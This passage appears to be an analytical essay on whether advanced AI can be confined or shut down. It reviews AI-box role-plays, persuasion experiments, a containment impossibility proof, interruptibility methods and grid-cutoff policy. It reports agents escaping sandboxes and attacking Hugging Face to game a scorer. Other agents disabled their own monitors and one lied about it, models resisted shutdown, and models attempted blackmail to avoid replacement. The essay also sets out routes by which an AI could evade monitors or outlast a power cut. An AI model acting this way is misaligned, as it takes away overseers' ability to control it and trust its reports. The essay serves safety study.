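If some leak is unavoidable, the obvious approach is to make it very small. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argues that a safe oracle should be much easier to specify than a safe AI that acts for itself. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would all give an independent AI different values, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

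He prefers "dumb" precautions for the box itself, such as a metal cage inside a concrete bunker. A superintelligence might hack an advanced electronic lock, but it can't break down a wall without limbs.

The keepers could also restrict the answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer would then carry at most log₂ 3 bits of information, or about 1.6. A thousand answers would carry at most about 1,585 bits, enough for some 200 characters of ordinary text, so an oracle would find it hard to persuade anyone. If the keepers asked for a probability to three digits instead, each answer could carry about ten bits, as much as six of the three-way answers.

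A single answer can have large effects even though this arithmetic limits how much an oracle can say. If its keepers ask whether a new drug is safe and give it to a billion people based on the answer, that one bit affects all of them. An oracle could also steer events over many years through its choice of answers, without sending a hidden message.

The keepers therefore need to know whether the answers are true. Armstrong suggests asking questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and checking a random sample. The keepers should pick the sample only after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could predict which answers they would check might answer only those truthfully. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers were all correct, the keepers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all answers were false.

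Checking a random sample of answers protects well against frequent lies but poorly against a single important one. If one answer in 100,000 is false, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. The method also leaves out the questions people would most want a superintelligence to answer, which are the ones they can't solve themselves. For these, Armstrong proposes putting the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, since a lie would work only if they all told the same one. This requires the oracles to be different enough that they don't independently choose the same lie.

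Armstrong acknowledges that weaknesses remain. An oracle with a text channel could offer its keepers a world without poverty or disease, along with anything they wanted for themselves. It could supply a brilliant design with a hidden flaw. It could also be so useful that the economy came to depend on it and nobody dared to switch it off. He still thinks an oracle is safer than an AI free to act, partly because the box would rule out many physical means of escape and leave persuasion as the main danger.

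### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to show that persuasion would be enough to get a confined AI released. People kept telling him they would never release one, whatever it said. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat while one of them played the gatekeeper, who alone could decide to let it out.

The rules he wrote afterwards require the gatekeeper to keep talking for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept a device that the AI could use to escape. The players may reveal who won, but never what they said.

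Yudkowsky played two games that year, promising to pay the gatekeeper $10 in one and $20 in the other if he failed. Both gatekeepers let him out. Other people then offered him as much as $5,000 if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, as he recalls in a passage quoted in *AI-box experiment*, an online article about the games. He stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

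Three wins out of five is hardly any evidence about how often people would give in. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for Yudkowsky's success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The games also don't show that higher stakes made the gatekeepers firmer. Both losses came in the three later games, but that would happen 30% of the time even if the stakes made no difference.

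The secrecy makes the games even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private because he expected readers to say they would have resisted that particular argument. He is probably right, but outsiders cannot tell whether the gatekeepers yielded to an argument about AI, to emotional pressure, or to something that would work only in a game. Yudkowsky described the results as strictly anecdotal.

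Other people have played since. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one gatekeeper's loss, and Tuxedage reports winning under modified rules in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Gatekeepers who simply refuse for two hours have little to report, so the published accounts probably overstate how often the AI wins.

The games show that some people who expected to hold firm gave in to a human who could only type. A real gatekeeper could leave the room, ask a colleague or demand proof of a promised cure, all of which the game forbids. But a real AI might have years instead of an evening to persuade the gatekeeper, and could offer a cure that worked.

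### How persuasive AI is now

Recent experiments are a much better guide to how persuasive AI is, although none involved a gatekeeper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human or AI. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, who prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

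In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than a neutral conversation did, and 6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. They also tested an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
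|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

When its output was limited in length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Its conversations contained about 12 factual claims instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The limit removed roughly 30% of the AI's effect, which gives some support to Armstrong's advice to restrict an oracle's output. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a trained expert, and a superintelligence might need far fewer words to persuade people.

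AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years.

When the researchers surveyed participants again, usually after about ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Although this decline would matter a great deal in an election, it would hardly matter for containment, because a confined AI would need the gatekeeper's agreement only long enough to be let out.

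Most everyday conversations give a persuader much less opportunity. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first group kept using the normal chatbot. The second used a version that quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

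Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect was statistically detectable on a broader measure of opinion, but was about a tenth as large as the open one.

This was partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. Even those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

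For confinement, this suggests forbidding the AI to discuss its own release and treating any attempt to do so as a warning sign. The AI would then have to influence its keepers through remarks about other subjects, which the 2026 chatbot did poorly. However, Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained and to raise its argument at most once per session. A confined superintelligence would choose its own tactics, and its keepers would talk to it every day about work they wanted its help with.

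The two experiments show that AI doesn't have to surpass human intelligence in general before it can out-argue the most skilled people. They didn't measure how often AI could win over a trained guard who expects manipulation. Moving the average member of the public by 14 points on a policy question is far easier than getting someone to break a rule they believe protects everyone's life.

### More than one gatekeeper

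Yudkowsky's games had a single gatekeeper, but the owners of a real facility could require several people to approve a release, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend for other safeguards. They could also let any one of those people shut the AI down.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, which was Yudkowsky's success rate. If the gatekeepers decide independently, its chance of persuading all three members of a committee is about 22%, and its chance of persuading all five members of a larger one is about 8%.

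The gatekeepers may not be independent, though. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI has found an argument that would work on anybody, and that otherwise each gatekeeper has a 50% chance of giving in. The chance of persuading one person is still 60%, but the chance of persuading all five is now 22.5%. Adding more gatekeepers will never bring it below 20%. Choosing people with different backgrounds and employers would help more than choosing five colleagues who want the same project to succeed.

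A committee can block only what it is asked to approve. If an engineer builds a machine from the AI's design, and the design contains a hidden flaw, the AI has affected the outside world without anyone voting to release it. To prevent this, the committee would also have to approve each important use of the AI's answers. That would be slow, and a company racing its rivals would be under pressure to skip it.

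### A proof about harmful programs

A checking program would be harder to manipulate than a committee, so the AI's keepers might want one to examine whatever the AI was about to run and block anything harmful. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no checker can do this perfectly for every possible program. They circulated a first version of the argument in 2016.

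Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can do this correctly in every case. Suppose such a method existed, called Halt. A programmer could then write a new program that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The new program runs forever if Halt predicts that the program it was given would stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it would run forever. When the new program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so a method that is always right can't exist.

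Alfonseca and colleagues carry this result over to harm in a few steps:

1. Let *R* be a program and *D* its input, which for a superintelligence could include the state of the world. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and always gives the right answer: TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm people, and FALSE if it would not.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If *T* ever stops, HaltHarm goes on to do something that harms people.
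3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. If it answers TRUE, then *T* stops. If it answers FALSE, then *T* runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary *T* and *I*. Since nothing can do that, the checker can't exist.

For example, suppose *T* checks each even number above 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. HaltHarm will then do harm only if Goldbach's 1742 conjecture is false. A checker that was right about every program would have to settle that question and every other mathematical question of the same form.

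Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when its program would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including HaltHarm. A strategy that met their definition would need the impossible checker, so no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

### What the proof leaves open

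The proof is correct, but much narrower than the title suggests. It rules out a method that can determine whether any given program will cause harm, but people can still judge particular programs. For example, a program that prints the number 4 and stops is clearly harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this and use "busy beavers" to illustrate how quickly the difficulty grows. These are the simple machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them, and in 2021 nobody knew which machine with five internal states was the busy beaver. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and programmers proved that it was the record holder from 1989, though the general problem remains undecidable.

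Developers can also choose which program they run. Engineers already prove that some critical software behaves correctly by writing it in a form that makes a proof possible. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods cover only very restricted programs, while a superintelligence would need enough freedom to work on epidemics or poverty. They may be right that nobody will manage to prove a superintelligence safe. A neural network with billions of connections is among the hardest kinds of software to prove correct, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harm. But the theorem does not show that these practical obstacles are permanent.

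A more basic gap is that the definition of containment requires the keepers to allow everything harmless. A checker can be completely safe if it may also return "unknown" and the keepers block the program whenever it does. The simplest version rejects everything, which takes one line of code, and a better one would approve only programs that come with a proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people must in practice accept some small rate of error, but the keepers can ensure that every error is a harmless program they refused to run. They would lose some of the AI's usefulness, as they do with a sealed box.

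Turing's result also assumes a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no new input has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, someone could find out whether it halts by waiting that long. With one gigabyte of memory, however, the number of steps has about 2.4 billion digits. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to real computers, but this gives no practical help in predicting what a large program will do.

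Physical barriers do not depend on predicting what an AI will do, so the limits that computability theory places on prediction do not apply to them. A prison wall stops a prisoner even if nobody knows what the prisoner is planning, and a computer with no power cannot run any program. Whether a barrier will hold is an engineering question, and AI agents have already got past software barriers during tests.

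The theorem also applies to ordinary computers. No checker can perfectly predict what every phone app will do, yet people use billions of programs with reasonable confidence. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point, but add that this confidence might be misplaced with a superintelligence. Their worry is sensible, but it is based on the AI's abilities and possible aims, which play no part in the proof.

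### Is control impossible in general?

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that people can't fully control advanced AI by any means. He points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even in principle, and that computer scientists normally check whether a problem has a solution before spending years on it. He then collects arguments from several fields that the control problem can't be solved.

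One of these is a dilemma about whether the person or the AI decides. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. An aligned car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for them. As the car's judgment replaces the passenger's, the passenger is safer from their own mistakes but has less control. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both safety and control.

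People can't have both complete control and complete safety, but the four cars are not equally bad. Most people would be content with the second, which obeys them and doesn't kill them. They would give up some control for a great deal of safety, much as they do when they take a taxi.

Yampolskiy insists on complete safety because he thinks safety can't be partial when humanity's survival is at stake. He studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution for that case would also work for easier ones. But if the worst case has no solution, weaker systems might still have one. He accepts, for example, that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

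The replies to the theorem therefore apply here too. A result about every possible AI does not determine whether a particular one can be contained, and operators who can't verify a system can refuse to run it. A barrier that reduced the risk of escape from 50% to 1% would be worth building, although Yampolskiy is right that a 1% risk of extinction would be far too high. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it.

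He also quotes an argument that is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on mathematics or on how clever the AI is. Even if a developer builds an AI and proves that it is safe, somebody else could copy it, remove the safeguards and distribute the result, or build an equally capable AI without them. To control every AI, people would have to control everyone who might build or copy one.

Yampolskiy doubts that any box would hold a superintelligence for long, but he still wants researchers to work on confinement and has proposed a protocol for it. He hopes that a good box would give people a little more time to find a permanent solution.

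## Do today's AI systems resist confinement and shutdown?

The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that an advanced AI will resist shutdown even if its goal is harmless. In Stuart Russell's example, a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) that this would undermine any plan to build an AI, check how capable it is and turn it off if its capabilities are alarming, because by then it might be able to prevent the shutdown.

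Suppose a machine sent to fetch coffee has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running, and a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is 81%, and disabling the switch would raise this to 90%. The calculation is the same if the goal is to cure cancer. But if tampering with the switch carried more than a 10% chance of being caught and stopped, the machine would do better to leave the switch alone. A weak AI may therefore accept shutdown because it is too likely to be stopped if it resists, and that reason would disappear if it became strong enough to resist successfully.

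The incentive applies to confinement too, since a sealed environment can cut an agent off from things that would help it reach its goal. The best-documented case so far involves agents whose goal was a good test score.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a secret code from a target program using a particular flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sealed computing environments called sandboxes and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break in the intended way.

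The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

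Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have had full marks on the first night. Instead, they spent the following days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked.

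METR found that stealing solutions was usually a secondary aim for the agents, although early reports, including one in The Decoder, gave it as their motive. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 joined mainly to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly to get solutions or other agents' records. Twenty-one gave helping their peers as one of their reasons.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, saying it would be manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

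Self-preservation seems to have mattered little to the agents. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks or crash their own runs, because the results might help the others. Coordinating agents recruited those that had little running time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances. One agent in the second group still had a large budget but concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Russell's argument fits this behavior better than a survival instinct does. Staying on is useful to his coffee machine only as a means of making coffee, and an agent that thinks its task is lost likewise has little reason to keep running.

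The evidence about the agents' motives is much weaker than the evidence about how many agents there were and how many messages they sent. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the three reviewers.

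### How people stopped it

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that people had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but decide that they need not stop the test. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken over an internal service, and takes the service offline. |
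| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and stops the test. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models and locks away their weights. |

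The attack was already fading when Hugging Face ended it. All the main coordinators had stopped on 12 July, and METR does not know why. It suspects that an outside process killed them unexpectedly, since none had mentioned running out of time. Hugging Face then shut out the remaining agents without knowing whose they were. One of them mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

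Other agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping a group of agents therefore does not undo their work, and a new group can continue it without being part of any plan.

OpenAI regained control because it owned the computers and held the weights, but it overlooked one little-used version of the research model until 29 July. Its worst failures came earlier and were organisational. Staff saw the first alert and judged it harmless, and on 5 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That is reassuring about those products, but developers have to test their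 most capable models before release, sometimes with the safeguards off.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, members of the US Congress cited it when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI has since published less dramatic cases. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. After its internal release, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed and paused access. They restored access to a limited group after adding monitoring of whole runs instead of single steps. In September, the company disclosed six more cases under a new reporting framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*,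 2026).

The total had reached 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Any count of such cases is therefore a minimum.

The October cases bear most directly on containment, because the agents weakened the systems people relied on to watch them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

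OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight, and says it has no satisfying explanation. In the first case, the agent could plausibly have been obeying instructions. Someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may have counted the alerts as messages. The false denial in the second case is harder to explain as obedience, although agents also misreport their work by mistake.

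The two explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions, or a rule that agents can't change monitoring settings, might be enough for an overzealous agent. If agents are learning to avoid oversight, clearer instructions might only teach them which actions people notice. Locking the monitoring settings would help in both cases, so developers can do it before they know which explanation is right.

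Companies other than OpenAI are also affected. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Experiments with an off switch

None of these incidents was a clean test of whether a model will let people turn it off. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried to run one. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. A model could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere with it and carry on.

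OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, took the early results as a sign that some OpenAI models avoid shutdown by default.

Critics replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because a model told to solve every problem and then warned of a shutdown was not told which mattered more to the user. Palisade therefore ran further tests with stricter wording on o3, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4. One version stated that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. The stricter wording reduced resistance but often did not eliminate it. *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (Barry, 2025) reports that the highest rate of resistance in any version of the experiment was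 97%.

A related objection is that the models were finishing a task rather than protecting themselves. The fall from 79 runs to 7 supports this, because a model that cared mainly about its own survival would have had the same reason to resist under either set of instructions. But models resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again, which could reflect concern for themselves or imitation of characters in such stories. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* reports that Palisade admitted it had no "robust explanations". In a cleaner experiment, researchers would announce the shutdown after the model had finished its work, when resisting could gain it only more running time.

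The objection is probably right that the models were just finishing a task in most of these runs, but an operator whose off switch fails has the same problem whatever the reason. Russell's coffee machine is also just finishing a task, and his argument doesn't require it to value its life. The reason does affect how easily people can fix the behaviour, and here the results are more encouraging, because one sentence in the instructions removed most of it.

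In June 2025, Anthropic published simulations in which it gave 16 models from several companies fictional office jobs, and some of them learned that they were about to be replaced. The legal scholar Peter Salib writes that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or worse to avoid replacement or shutdown. But the researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few harmless options, so the results show what models may do under pressure and are only weak evidence of how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

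### Agents that do not mind interruption

Developers could try to remove an AI's incentive to resist shutdown. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong proposed one method in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying boxes in from a yard and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. On half of its trips to the yard it rains, and someone switches it off and carries it inside before it earns anything. If the robot learns from its average reward, it will start to stay indoors, because a trip to the yard earns an average of only 5 points. Its owners have taught it to avoid being interrupted, though they wanted to protect it from the rain.

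Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the agent learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it. They proved that Q-learning, a common method, can already do this. Suppose an action earns a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s′*. Q-learning moves its estimate of the action's value towards

*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s′*, *a*),

where γ reduces the weight of later rewards and the maximum is over every action *a* that the agent could take next. An interruption changes what the robot does in the yard, but it does not change the best thing the robot could have done there. The estimate stays at 10 (if γ is 1), and the robot keeps going outside. Another common method, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent actually takes next, so it needs a small modification.

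The weakness of this design is that an indifferent agent has no reason to protect its off switch, even though it has no reason to resist it. It might break the switch by accident, or build a second agent without one. The proof covers agents that learn by trial and error over unlimited attempts and start again after each interruption. Today's agents, by contrast, learn much of what they know about shutdown from human writing, and can work out how it would affect a task without having experienced it.

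### Agents that want to be shut down

Conitzer examines the opposite idea, already proposed by other researchers, of making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI would do useful work only as a second choice, or in exchange for a promise that people would turn it off afterwards. If it became powerful enough to get past its barriers, it would switch itself off.

The design puts a deliberately weak sandbox inside another that is as strong as possible, with a simple, fast off switch just outside the inner one. Developers choose the inner barriers so that any worrying ability would also let the AI get through them. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it receives a visit, so an AI that gained free access to the internet could immediately get the shutdown it wanted. This is one of Bostrom's tripwires, except that the AI is trying to set it off.

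Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions held:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, there is a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch immediately.
4. Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

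He considers these assumptions strong, and each could fail. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or a new model might skip the intermediate level. An AI whose main goal was to be shut down might first make large changes to the world so that nobody could restart it. Training might also give an AI a goal other than the intended one. Current models already weigh several instructions against one another, and a model that had learned to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it finished its other work.

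The fourth assumption depends on people, and July's events give little reason to trust it. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that an internal service had been taken over. A company whose AI kept switching itself off would be under similar pressure to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. If the company succeeded and the economy came to rely on the AI, a later shutdown could itself be a disaster. Conitzer therefore recommends the design only in addition to other safeguards.

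### Why these agents were stoppable

The agents' escape is better evidence about superintelligence than people's success in stopping them afterward. A more capable AI could find any flaw that these agents found, and probably others, so an environment that failed to hold them would not hold a superintelligence. But people could stop these agents only because the agents had weaknesses that a superintelligence might not have.

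The agents had a narrow aim and drew attention to themselves while pursuing it. They caused an outage, set off alerts and discussed their plans in messages that investigators could later read. METR found frequent attempts to get round automated checks but only rare and weak signs of trying to hide from people. An AI planning a treacherous turn would have avoided attention while it still depended, as these agents did, on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

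The recovery shows that, in the nearer term, a barrier can fail without people losing control for good. OpenAI responded by rebuilding its research environment and tightening its monitoring, which is the kind of learning from failure that Kraus expected. However, 26 days passed between the first alert and the shutdown of most of the research models. That was quick enough for agents pursuing a better test score, but it would be dangerously slow for an AI that was using the time to copy itself elsewhere.

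## Could authorities switch off an AI running on known machines?

OpenAI was able to end the July incident because it owned the computers and wanted to stop the agents. A government would have a harder time if it knew which building an AI was running in but the companies involved couldn't or wouldn't turn it off. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that neither federal nor state officials in the US could then cut the electricity both quickly and legally.

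They chose a moderately dangerous AI because officials might disregard the law if civilisation were at stake. They also assume that the AI can't quickly move elsewhere. If it could copy itself to other computers before anyone noticed and ordered a shutdown, cutting the power to one building would achieve little.

Even in this favourable case, authorities may have to do some searching. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so the places that could run a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have trained it.

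### Six ways to stop it

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the cheapest and most precise at the bottom.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
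| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to cut the AI off | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection keeps the AI online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
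| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Officials would consider cutting the power only after other responses had failed, because it affects everyone with computers in the building, whereas cancelling a password affects one agent. Those other responses could fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the AI had turned the company's own monitoring and passwords against it, or because people could not agree in time that the AI was out of control.

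The second step has already shown a weakness. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have obtained and used accounts their operators did not know about.

### An agent on leased machines

In the white paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model from its developer and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines.

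Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more accounts for itself under the firm's verified billing arrangements, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. Throughout, it gives the firm false activity logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

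At this point the firm hasn't detected the problem, nobody can cancel accounts they don't know about, and the developer can't shut the agent down. The data centre's operator could still turn off the machines, but it has little reason to cut off a paying customer whose records look normal. If the operator refused, a court could order it to act, but that would take time.

Nothing in the example requires a superintelligence, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into an outside company and weakened their own monitoring.

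### Why cutting the grid connection may not work

NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes how engineers design data centres to keep running through a power cut. When the grid voltage drops, batteries immediately power the computers for long enough to start a generator. Some sites also count disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand.

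On 10 July 2024, a fault on one transmission line caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched themselves to backup power, and most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours. In a larger event in Virginia on 22 July 2026, data centres using about 3,800 megawatts left the grid without warning after a line failed, according to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region. That was almost 4% of demand on PJM's grid at the time.

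If a utility disconnected a data centre to stop an AI, the centre's batteries and generators would start up and keep the AI running for as long as the generators had fuel. Somebody would have to go into the building to turn them off, and a person who could do that could also unplug the AI's computers. This is a good reason to agree with Colgan and colleagues that cutting grid power is at best a weak backstop.

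Disconnecting many data centres at once could also harm the grid, because voltage and frequency rise when a large amount of demand disappears. In July 2026, when the first data centres disconnected, the voltage rose enough to make a second group disconnect. PJM got supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, so the grid can survive a shock of this size. Authorities cutting off a whole region would still be wise to do it in stages, but that would give an AI more warning.

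### Who could give the order

The US government already has an emergency power that looks suitable. *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has been issuing orders that let grid operators make data centres use their own generators when demand is very high. The department issued six of these orders between May and late July, and *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes another in October. By late July no grid operator had used the power, though one, PJM, had once told data centres to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes.

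These orders would not stop an AI, because they are meant to free up electricity for other customers while the data centres keep running. A president could try to stretch the emergency laws further. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration willing to do that might also find a legal argument for cutting off an AI. But the argument would be untested, and a utility might want a judge's opinion before disconnecting a large customer.

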